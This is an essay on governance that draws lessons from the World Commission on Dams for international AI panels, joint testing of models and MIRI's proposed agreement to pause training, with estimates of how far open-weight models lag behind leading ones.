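In April 1997 the Bank and the World Conservation Union (IUCN) brought 39 people to a two-day workshop in Gland, Switzerland. The Bank's involvement attracted companies, and IUCN's reassured campaigners who distrusted the Bank. IUCN had insisted on inviting everyone from the most radical activists to the most conservative businesses, and on discussing how to weigh the options for supplying water and energy rather than how to build better dams.

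The participants had come to plan a second stage of the Bank's study. They agreed instead on an independent commission that would review large dams everywhere, assess the alternatives and propose standards.

The only official from a national ministry who attended was from China. A leading campaigner told Dubash and colleagues that the anti-dam movement would not have taken part if governments had been strongly involved, because the movement opposed their water and energy policies.

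The workshop did not make clear who would choose the commissioners. A working group of Bank and IUCN staff thought the decision was theirs, but the other participants expected a say. The group chose South Africa's water minister, Kader Asmal, as chairman, and both sides found him acceptable. He had approved part of a large dam scheme in Lesotho and had long been a human rights and anti-apartheid activist.

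Campaigners called the group's first list of ten commissioners "an insult" because it included nobody from an affected community and no active opponent of dams. They threatened more than once to leave, the working group threatened to go ahead without them, and Asmal threatened to resign. The dispute ended in January 1998, three months late, after the working group took in a few representatives of the rival interests. The main change was to add Medha Patkar, a founder of Narmada Bachao Andolan (Struggle to Save the Narmada River), to the commission. Brazil's movement of dam-affected people thought most of the commissioners favoured dams but stayed in the process because Patkar was on the commission.

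| Background | Commissioners |
|---|---|
| Movements and campaign groups | Medha Patkar (India), Joji Cariño (Philippines), Judy Henderson (Australia), Deborah Moore (United States) |
| Industry and dam engineering | Göran Lindahl (Sweden), Jan Veltrop (United States) |
| Governments and public agencies | Kader Asmal (South Africa), Lakshmi Chand Jain (India), Shen Guoyi (China), Donald Blackmore (Australia) |
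| Universities | José Goldemberg (Brazil), Thayer Scudder (United States) |

Lindahl was chief executive of ABB, an engineering company that supplied equipment for dams. Veltrop was a past president of the International Commission on Large Dams, the dam builders' professional association. Companies had taken little interest in the selection, and some of their representatives later complained that the campaigners had outmanoeuvred them.

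### Serving in a personal capacity

All the commissioners served in a personal capacity and could not commit their organisations to anything. This gave them standing without requiring anyone to recognise those organisations. Patkar and Lindahl could work together without her movement conceding that ABB had any right to help build dams, or ABB accepting that she spoke for the villagers of the Narmada valley.

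The commissioners owed their places to their reputations among campaigners, engineers or officials, and they needed to keep those people's trust. Those from campaign groups consulted their allies before each meeting. Patkar also kept protesting, and once took eight months away from the commission's work for the Narmada campaign, spending part of that time in jail. In mid-2000 she came to a meeting in Cape Town weak from a hunger strike and showed Lindahl, who had arrived by private jet, photographs of the villagers.

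Lindahl's position weakened for a different reason. By late 1999 ABB had given up most of its hydropower business, and other companies no longer thought he was the best person to speak for them. He offered to give up his seat to another industry representative, but the other commissioners refused because they had spent more than a year learning to work together. Lindahl stayed, and the industry felt even less well represented on the panel.

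The commission raised most of its budget of just under $10 million from 53 contributors. It asked for money without conditions, although a few donors influenced small parts of the work. Governments and international bodies gave 88 per cent. Companies gave about $917,000, roughly a tenth of the total, so it would be hard to claim that the industry had bought the result. Dubash and colleagues found that the funding caused no serious dispute, although many other matters did.

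A wider consultative forum of 68 organisations, including campaign groups, dam companies, banks and ministries, commented on the commission's work. It met only three times, once after the report had come out. The commissioners never showed it their provisional findings, partly because they feared that outside pressure would disrupt their negotiations. Withholding them probably helped the commissioners agree, but it meant that companies and governments saw the conclusions too late to change them.

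### Evidence before recommendations

The commissioners did not start by debating how to judge a dam. They began with joint fact-finding, in which opponents agree on what to investigate and study the same results before arguing about what to do. The World Commission on Dams' *Dams and Development* (2000) lists the main sources of evidence:

- eight detailed case studies of large dams, which used a common method, and two country studies, of India and China;
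- a survey of 125 dams to check the findings of the case studies;
- 17 reviews of subjects such as resettlement, finance and alternatives to dams;
- four regional consultations, attended by 1,400 people from 59 countries;
- 947 submissions from more than 80 countries.

Asmal borrowed the idea of sufficient consensus from his party, the African National Congress, and did not let any one commissioner veto the whole report. He had the commissioners settle the easier questions first. By the time they reached the most divisive issues, they had all put in too much work to walk away easily.

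Some commissioners also learned from the shared study. At the first meeting, a commissioner who worked with displaced people showed another, whose company was supplying equipment for a dam, pictures of the terrible resettlement conditions there. Later, an engineer on the panel who had never seen how resettled communities lived was reportedly much moved by meeting them.

The commissioners had decades of records to examine, whereas the scientists who discussed nuclear test detection in 1958 had data from only one underground explosion. Nor was any commissioner there to defend a government's negotiating position. But the commissioners examined only a small share of all dams, about 1,000 in varying depth, and often lacked records of what a river or community had been like before the dam. Ethiopia's government later objected that the sample was too small and that the dams in the case studies were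 too old to reflect better recent practice.

### A signed report and a separate comment

The commission published its report in London on 16 November 2000. It concluded that dams had made an "important and significant contribution" to development, but that in too many cases they had done unacceptable and often unnecessary harm to people and the environment. Dams had displaced an estimated 40 to 80 million people. Irrigation dams typically fell short of their targets and did not recover their costs, while hydropower dams came closer to meeting their targets.

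The main recommendation was to identify everyone whose rights a project would affect, or who would bear its risks, and to negotiate with them before choosing a dam. Developers had long counted the risks that investors took voluntarily, and the commissioners wanted them to give equal attention to the risks imposed on people who had never agreed to them. Projects affecting indigenous and tribal peoples would need their free, prior and informed consent. For everyone else, the report used the looser test of public acceptance, which disappointed groups of displaced people. The report set out 26 guidelines but did not call for a moratorium.

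All the remaining commissioners signed. Lindahl and Patkar missed the last meeting, and the head of ABB's environment division approved the text in Lindahl's place. Patkar added a separate comment calling dams a symptom of an unjust model of development. She could therefore support the common findings without telling her movement that they went far enough.

Most international campaign groups welcomed the report and asked public banks to stop funding new dams until the banks complied with it. A minority rejected it. Philip Williams, the founder of the International Rivers Network, called it "an unacceptable compromise for the global anti-dam movement" because it blamed bad planning rather than dams themselves.

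### Who refused the report and who used it

India and China, two of the four largest dam-building countries, began cooperating less before the commission finished its work. In 1998 India withdrew permission for a public hearing there, and the commission held its South Asian hearing in Sri Lanka. Shen Guoyi resigned in early 2000, and the Chinese government did not reply to a request for a replacement. It gave no formal reason, though Dubash and colleagues suspect it was uneasy about the range of views on the panel.

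After publication, China told the World Bank that negotiating with affected people conflicted with Chinese procedures, which it described as more democratic. India's water officials called the data questionable and complained that the commissioners had ignored the much larger number of people who depend on dams for water. Nepal said that the guidelines would create "confusion and chaos" because it already had laws on most of these matters. The three main international associations for dams, hydropower and irrigation were also critical.

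The World Bank consulted seven of its borrowing countries. Their governments approved of the report's general values but refused to accept new conditions on loans. The Bank then declined to adopt the guidelines and promised only to use the report as a "valuable reference". Campaigners found this hard to accept from an institution that had helped set up the commission and had often imposed conditions on borrowers. In a letter of March 2001, they warned that they might be less willing to join the Bank's future dialogues.

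Others made more use of the report. The US Export-Import Bank put parts of it into draft guidelines, and the Swedish construction company Skanska said it would try to follow the recommendations. In South Africa, the water ministry, dam engineers and campaigners held a joint meeting in 2001 on how to apply them. The developers of dams in Laos and Uganda assessed their own projects against the commission's guidelines and publicised mostly favourable results, which shows how easily developers can use a voluntary standard to promote their projects.

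The European Union went further in 2004, requiring its members to ensure that hydropower projects above 20 megawatts respected international criteria, including the commission's, before approving them to earn credits for its carbon market.

### Consent and influence

The most common explanation for the report's limited success is that governments never consented to it. Three commissioners held government posts when the commission began, but they served in a personal capacity and could not bind their ministries. The Bank had arranged the Gland meeting mainly with companies, campaigners and experts, yet it later treated the reactions of borrowing governments as the decisive test of the report.

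This explanation is convincing for formal adoption, but more consultation might not have produced a better outcome. Dubash and colleagues think a text negotiated among all the interested parties would have changed little and lost the movements' support. Some governments would probably also have objected to any rule that gave affected people real bargaining power. The movements joined partly because governments were not in control, but not having taken part gave governments a reason to ignore the result.

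The opposing view is that the report changed practice without being formally adopted. *Reflections on the WCD as a Mechanism of Global Governance* (Dubash, 2010) argues that such commissions are better at spreading norms than at making global rules, and that no other plausible forum lets poor and powerless people take a credible part in these debates. Bosshard's *The right course for rivers* defended the recommendations ten years after publication, though he had campaigned on dams since before the commission existed.

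Some evidence supports this view. Since 2018 the World Bank has required free, prior and informed consent from indigenous peoples in some circumstances, a commitment it would not make in 2001. But the UN General Assembly had endorsed the same principle in its 2007 declaration on indigenous peoples' rights, so the commission deserves only part of the credit.

The number of dams built is weaker evidence. Schulz and Adams (2022) describe a pause in new projects after the commission, followed by a resurgence with new coalitions of funders and builders. The pause partly continued an earlier trend, since the number of planned dams was already falling before the commission reported. The resurgence suggests that governments would have had other sources of money even if the World Bank had fully adopted the commission's recommendations.

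The commission gave campaigners and some funders a standard they could cite, but not the means to enforce it. Governments might have found the report harder to dismiss if they had promised at the start to answer each recommendation publicly. They could still have rejected any recommendation, so the movements need not have feared losing control of the text.

### A similar panel on AI

AI developers and their opponents could use much of this design. A panel of company scientists, officials, independent researchers and protesters could examine how well companies have kept their safety promises and what went wrong in incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face. PauseAI could join without dropping its demand for a pause, just as Patkar did not have to stop opposing dams. Stop AI might refuse to endorse a report that allowed any development to resume, but it could add a comment of its own. The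 opponents should help choose the members, since the campaigners at Gland would not have trusted a panel chosen only by the World Bank and IUCN.

Having members serve in a personal capacity would help less with AI than it did with dams. Much of the evidence about dams came from public agencies and people living nearby, whereas AI companies hold most of the records of how they train and test their models. An employee on the panel could speak freely but could not release those records without the company's permission. The companies would therefore have to promise the panel access to them before it began work.

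Opponents of dams also had more power to get builders to negotiate than AI protesters have over AI companies. They had delayed construction and helped drive the World Bank out of major projects. AI protesters have blocked the entrances to a few offices, and the companies have had little trouble raising money. To get the companies to take part, a government would probably have to make it a condition of something they want, such as public contracts.

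Joint fact-finding is also better suited to harm that has already happened. The commissioners could count displaced families and compare a dam's output with its builders' forecasts. The catastrophe that PauseAI fears most has not occurred, and case studies cannot settle how likely it is. An AI panel might agree on whether a safeguard had failed and still disagree about whether to build the next model.

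The commission took two and a half years, which did little harm because the dams it studied would stand for decades. A panel on AI that began work during the Seoul summit in May 2024 and took as long would have reported in November 2026, long after companies had replaced the models it started with. An AI panel would therefore need to publish findings every few months, and its members would have less time to learn to trust one another before they had to agree.

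## Applying the arrangements to AI testing and to a pause

A panel modelled on the World Commission on Dams could judge what AI companies have already done. Testing new models jointly, or halting their training, would also need the cooperation of governments that dispute one another's status. In a hypothetical example, talks on both tasks could include the United States, China, Taiwan, the European Union, five AI companies (three American and two Chinese) and a coalition of protest groups.

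### Who refuses whom over testing

The talks could build on a network that government testing institutes formed in November 2024, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the UK's AI Security Institute, lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Neither China nor Taiwan is a member.

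The network has run three joint testing exercises. The second examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third examined agents, which plan and carry out tasks with software tools. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). Neither the department's account of the second exercise nor UK AISI's account of the third lists the United States as a participant.

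The American institute hosted the network's members in San Diego in December 2025. Two months later NIST (2026), the US standards agency, said the institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions. China might well see the network as a group of countries friendly to the United States, so inviting China to apply for membership is probably the wrong way to begin.

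| Refusal | Reason | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| China refuses Taiwan | Taiwan's claim to be a separate state | A naming formula, as at APEC |
| The United States and China refuse each other's testers | Fear of spying | Each tests at home, and they compare methods before results |
| The United States refuses a global regulator | Loss of control over its own companies | Advisory meetings outside the UN |
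| Companies refuse foreign officials | Trade secrets, and fear that the EU would use the results to penalise them | A clause barring regulators from using shared results as evidence |
| Protest groups refuse companies | Companies have no right to impose the risk | A mixed panel whose members serve in a personal capacity |
| Companies refuse protest groups | Nobody elected them, and some break the law | A conduct test that excludes only groups that use or endorse violence |

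The clause on evidence would be the hardest of these to obtain. The EU has binding rules for general-purpose models and could hardly promise to ignore proof that a company had broken them. It could instead promise to gather its own evidence before imposing a penalty, which would give companies some protection but not immunity.

### Four steps towards shared testing

The talks could open with a dozen technical experts from the American, Chinese, European and Taiwanese sides, all attending in a personal capacity. There would be no delegations, so the organisers would not yet have to decide what to call Taiwan. Singapore would be a sensible host because it helped lead the last two exercises and has good relations with both the United States and China. The experts would only have to answer whether two institutes can test the same model and get the same score. Washington or Beijing could block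 this step by forbidding its experts to travel, but the companies and protest groups could not block it.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026. It covers how to choose tests, keep results comparable, draw out a model's full abilities and keep records. The text is public, so Chinese testers can follow the same procedure without joining the network.

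Some in China are interested in such a procedure. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) call for countries to coordinate their safety evaluations so that the evidence is comparable and others can review it. Zeng works at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Ó hÉigeartaigh at Cambridge, and the contributors included people from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. The report is not a statement of Chinese government policy, but the government is unlikely to find its recommendations offensive.

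The experts could try out the procedure on open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Each institute would run the same tests on the same American and Chinese models, so any difference between the institutes' scores beyond chance would come from the testing. Unlike the American and Soviet scientists of 1959, the institutes could then settle any dispute about methods before a treaty depended on it.

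The parties could adopt the procedure by sufficient consensus, which might mean agreement from the American and Chinese institutes and three of the five companies, including at least one from each country. Either government could then block it, and so could the companies of either country if they acted together. Taiwan, the EU and the protest groups could comment on the procedure but not veto it.

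**Exchange of results.** Each institute would next share its findings on closed models. UK AISI summarises advice from Canada's institute, which argues for being as open as possible about a test's purpose and method but withholding dangerous material, such as biological or cyber test questions and successful ways of defeating a model's safeguards. Taiwan could lodge its results with the EU, much as East Germany signed the test ban in Moscow, so that no Chinese official would have to accept a document from a Taiwanese ministry.

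No single party could stop the exchange, but each could withhold its own results. The parties would be less tempted to do so if they swapped results simultaneously, each on a similar number of models. Habits of sharing are also weak. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's assessment of 24 countries found relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses in only six, and for cross-border notification and joint exercises in only seven.

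More people can block access to models than any other step, because a company can refuse a tester and its government can forbid it to agree. Neither the US nor the Chinese government is likely to let the other's officials handle the weights of an unreleased model. A foreign institute could instead write some of the test questions and watch the home institute run them. It would have to write new questions each time, because a developer that had seen the old ones could train its next model to pass them.

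The protest groups would have no reason to believe results that only companies and governments had seen. A mixed panel could read the full reports in confidence and say publicly whether the testers followed the procedure. If the talks stalled before the fourth step, the parties would still have a shared method and a record of exchanged results, which is more than Washington and Beijing have now.

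### MIRI's draft agreement

A pause requires far more from its members than testing does. The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They want a halt that could last decades, because they think nobody knows how to make a superintelligent system safe. They concede that the political will for their plan does not exist.

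The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. That limit is about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for a model it released in late 2024. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need advance approval, and smaller ones need none. Members also restrict research that would make training more efficient, because otherwise the same number of operations would produce more capable models every year.

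The United States and China would lead as the only initial members of an Executive Council, which would act by consensus. Each could veto any decision by the technical body that runs the inspections. The Council could admit other members later. Other states could suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but the Council could change the agreement without their consent.

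Members would have to hand over a great deal of information:

- **Chips:** a register of every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register is due within 120 days and members update it every 90 days.
- **Transfers:** 14 days' notice before moving AI chips.
- **Training:** the code, the data and the expected number of operations for each run that needs approval.

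American and Chinese inspectors must both attend a medium-sized training run and approve it in writing. A French or Indian laboratory would therefore need permission from the United States and China to train a medium-sized model, but its own government would have no equivalent power over American or Chinese laboratories.

The rule on surprise inspections has a serious weakness. Any member may request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, but the Council must approve it by consensus, so China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own territory. Scher and colleagues take the idea of challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. The draft does let both powers keep using their own satellites and spies, and it promises protection and asylum to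 whistleblowers, but a pause between rivals also needs inspections that the suspect cannot refuse.

Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to states outside the agreement, though those states could still rent computing power in monitored data centres. If an outside state tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its data centres. A member that withdrew would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters.

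Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to accept all this at once. They describe a hypothetical path that starts with a joint American-Chinese declaration and research on verification. Secure communication channels, confidential yearly disclosures and advance notice of large training runs would follow, and binding limits would come only after those. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 would fit into the second stage.

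### Taiwan, Europe, companies and the public

The articles of the draft do not mention Taiwan, but the commentary does, because of the island's chip factories. It suggests copying the arrangement under which the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects Taiwan's reactors. Taiwan would declare that it considered itself bound and would admit inspectors. This is sensible, but the articles would need changing to allow it. As they stand, members would presume against selling chip-making machines to anyone outside a member state, which would eventually leave the factories that are most important to monitor without new machines.

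A signed arrangement like the one for Taiwan's tuna fleet would be safer than a declaration, because it could give Taiwan rights as well as duties. Taiwan could sign with the head of the technical body, so Beijing would not have to sign anything alongside Taipei. Taiwan would count every chip that left its factories, and in return it would be entitled to buy equipment and take part in decisions about how inspectors work there.

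The EU has more leverage than its role in the draft reflects. A Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the lithography machines that produce the most advanced chips. Under the draft, even sales of such equipment between members need the Council's unanimous approval, so Washington and Beijing would decide where ASML could sell, and the EU would have no vote. The EU could reasonably demand a seat on the Council before agreeing.

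The draft binds companies only through their governments. Companies may keep their chips and go on running existing models under inspection, but they have no seat and no formal right to be consulted. Excluding them avoids the conflict of interest that the tobacco treaty guards against, but it also wastes their knowledge, since the inspectors would have to recognise forbidden training in software that the companies wrote. An advisory committee of company engineers, with no say over the limits, would help.

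Protest groups have no seat either. The nearest thing to a public role is whistleblower protection, which covers employees, contractors and researchers who report violations. The head of the technical body may also publish information when doing so could reduce the risk of extinction, but nobody can require the head to publish it. The coalition in the example could ask for a mixed panel with the right to read inspection reports. Without one, the public would have to rely on two governments' assurances that a pause lasting decades was real.

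### How long a pause can tolerate an absence

If an outsider trails the leading developers by *L* months and keeps training at its old pace while the members pause, it catches up after *L* months. If it slows to a fraction *r* of that pace, it takes *L* ÷ *r* months.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has measured a lag that can serve as *L*. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date when the leading model was not clearly better. The average gap was four months, or six if the open model must score higher than the one it is catching up with. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap for cyber abilities alone at six to seven months in October.

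Open models may lag further behind closed ones than public tests indicate. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and companies do not always release their best systems. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the gap is almost twice what public tests show, which would make it nearly eight months.

| Lag (*L*) | Same pace | Half the pace | One-sixth of the pace |
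|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 8 months | 24 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 12 months | 36 months |
| 8 months | 8 months | 16 months | 48 months |

The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- The best open-weight model stands in for the outsider.
- Members really do stop, and do not store up new methods in small experiments.
- The outsider has enough chips and does not depend on learning from the leaders' new models, which in practice it probably does to some extent.
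- Test scores measure the abilities that matter.

Most of the leading open models are Chinese, so the first column roughly describes an American pause without China. A three-month pause would leave the Americans between one and five months ahead, and a one-year pause would put them behind. Scher and colleagues similarly estimate that the United States would gain about six months by pausing alone.

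They expect a joint American-Chinese pause to last "a couple of years" before the next developer catches up. Since anyone can download an open model that is only four months behind, by Epoch's figure, this estimate implies that the outsider would advance at about a sixth of the old pace, as in the last column. That is plausible for a developer with fewer chips and no new Chinese models to build on.

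The absence of a single American company would be worse than that of most governments. If a court exempted one of the three from the pause, its lag might be close to zero and the others would have little reason to keep pausing. Taiwan has no frontier developer and so no lag of its own, but if its factories supplied chips to an outsider, they could cut that outsider's lag from two years to a few months. Europe's absence would take longer to have this effect, because building a chip factory around ASML's machines takes years, although a European developer such as Mistral could also continue training. The protest groups' absence would not change the calculation, and would matter only if voters stopped believing in the pause.

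### When a party will attend

Kaplow's point that talks have drawbacks of their own implies that a party attends if its expected gain outweighs the harm of being seen with parties it does not recognise. The expected gain is the value of a successful result multiplied by how much attending raises the chance of getting it, less anything the party would have to give up.

The following numbers are invented to show how the condition works. Suppose a good result is worth 20 points to the protest groups. They think they have a 40 per cent chance of bringing it about if they are in the same room as the companies, so their expected gain is 8 points. They think the chance falls to 5 per cent if they are in a separate room, which reduces their expected gain to 1 point.

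| Party | Arrangement | Expected gain | Cost of being seen | Attends? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Taiwan sits as "Taiwan" | 6 | 10 | No |
| China | Taiwan sits as "Chinese Taipei" | 6 | 4 | Yes |
| Taiwan | It sits as "Chinese Taipei" | 5 | 3 | Yes |
| AI company | Same room as protest groups | 4 | 5 | No |
| AI company | Separate rooms | 4 | 2 | Yes |
| Protest groups | Same room as companies | 8 | 6 | Yes |
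| Protest groups | Separate rooms | 1 | 2 | No |

The naming formula works because it brings China's cost of attending below its gain, while Taiwan's gain still exceeds its own cost. If voters in Taiwan came to hate the name, raising Taiwan's cost from 3 to 6, Taiwan would stay away under the same formula.

With separate rooms, the company now attends but the protest groups stay away, as some Afghan women did when the UN offered them a separate session in Doha. A mixed panel might work better. If a company scientist attended in a personal capacity, the disadvantage to the company of sharing a room might fall from 5 to 3, and both sides would come.

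Neither device helps when a party would lose from the agreement itself. A government whose companies are four months behind might value the safety of a pause at 5 but its chance to catch up at 9, so its expected gain from joining would be minus 4. It would stay away even if nobody ever saw its delegates. The members would have to change what it gains, for instance by offering supervised access to advanced chips. If that access were worth 6, the expected gain would rise to 2, and a naming formula could matter again. MIRI's draft similarly changes the incentives by refusing to sell chips to outsiders, which makes staying out less attractive.

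Washington's objection to a global regulator is also about control, which it refuses to give up. It already attends UN meetings and loses little by being seen there, so a different seating plan would not resolve the objection.

### Would inclusion take too long?

Critics of broad talks can cite Taiwan's long wait to join the World Trade Organization, or the Afghan delegations that took about three months to agree on procedure. AI companies may release several generations of models in that time, and the lag calculation starts only once a pause is in place.

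Small groups can also be slow. The network of testing institutes, which does not include China, has ten members on fairly good terms, yet it took 20 months to produce its first guidance document. Much of the delay came from the difficulty of the subject and the members' other work. Including a few Chinese and Taiwanese experts would probably have added weeks, mostly at the start.

The objection is stronger for a pause. Washington and Beijing would have to settle the limits and inspections between themselves, because a pause would not work without both of them and a larger meeting would give each more excuses for delay. Taiwan's arrangement should be ready to sign on the same day as theirs, since inspectors would need its factories' records to count new chips. The EU could negotiate its seat in parallel. The protest groups would need access to the reports once inspections began, but they would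 not need to approve the text.

If the two governments believed that a dangerous system was only months away, they should stop training before negotiating with everyone else. The nuclear powers' moratorium of 1958 also began without a treaty.

### Would outsiders obey?

A small group can enforce some of its rules without other governments' consent. A government that cannot buy advanced chips will find it hard to train a frontier model, even if it rejects the Executive Council's authority. But this depends on the members controlling the chip supply, and China is already building its own. Enforcement also depends on threats that the members could carry out. Few governments would believe a threat to bomb a data centre in Russia, for example, because doing so would risk nuclear war. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its weapons programme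 despite sanctions.

Other rules, such as those against chip smuggling, need states to help willingly. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and a million H100 chips into China, and a pause would make smuggled chips more valuable. Customs officers in third countries would have to look for them, and governments there would have to share what the officers found. A state can join an agreement to get access to chips and then do very little of this work.

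The states left out would also have a fair complaint, much like the one France and China had about the test ban. MIRI's draft would let the United States and China decide how much AI everyone else may develop, and judge for themselves whether an attack on someone else's data centre was justified.

The Council could answer part of this complaint by adding a few members elected by the other states, just as the outer circle in the two-track plan for the AI summits might elect some of the core. To keep decisions quick, elected members could vote on inspections and on the use of force but have no veto over technical limits. An inspection could then go ahead unless a large majority opposed it, so neither China nor the United States could shield its own sites from inspection. Both would dislike this, but each would gain the power to inspect the other.
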